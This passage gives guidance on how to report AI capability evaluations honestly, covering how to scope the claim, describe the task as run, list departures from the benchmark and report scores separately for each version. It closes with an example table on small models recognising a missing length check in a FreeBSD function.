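A report should begin by stating the claim narrowly enough that a reader can see which steps are part of the skill. "The model can find vulnerabilities" is too vague, whereas a reader can see from "The model can recognise this type of memory error in a function that someone else has selected" that searching is not included.

The report should then describe the task as the evaluator ran it, which may differ from the published benchmark. The description should include the exact model and its settings, the prompt, the tools, the time and computing allowed, what the harness keeps in memory, and the number of attempts. The report should also state how the evaluator chose the final answer and which faults justified a rerun. Starace's rerun script, for example, repeated runs that had crashed or never started, but not runs that had produced wrong answers.

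Evaluators should list every departure from the original task in one place, even those they consider harmless. For each one, they should state who or what supplied it, whether that source had access to the answers, and whether they chose it before or after looking at test results. METR also asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why. They should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

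If two versions of the task differ in a way that could matter to the claim, each needs its own score, from the same model on the same questions. ARC Prize does this by publishing Astra's results from both harnesses. An average of the two scores would not measure performance in either condition, and publishing only the higher score would hide the difference.

Fort's test on the FreeBSD function could be reported in this form:

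| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Six inexpensive models can recognise a missing length check in an isolated function |
| Task as run | One function, one response per run, no tools, three runs per model on each version |
| Departures from searching FreeBSD | A person who knew the location selected the function; the prompt said that the input came from the network |
| Score on the faulty version | 18 of 18 runs found the bug |
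| Score on the repaired version | 12 of 18 runs reported a bug that was not there |
| Score for finding the function | Not measured |
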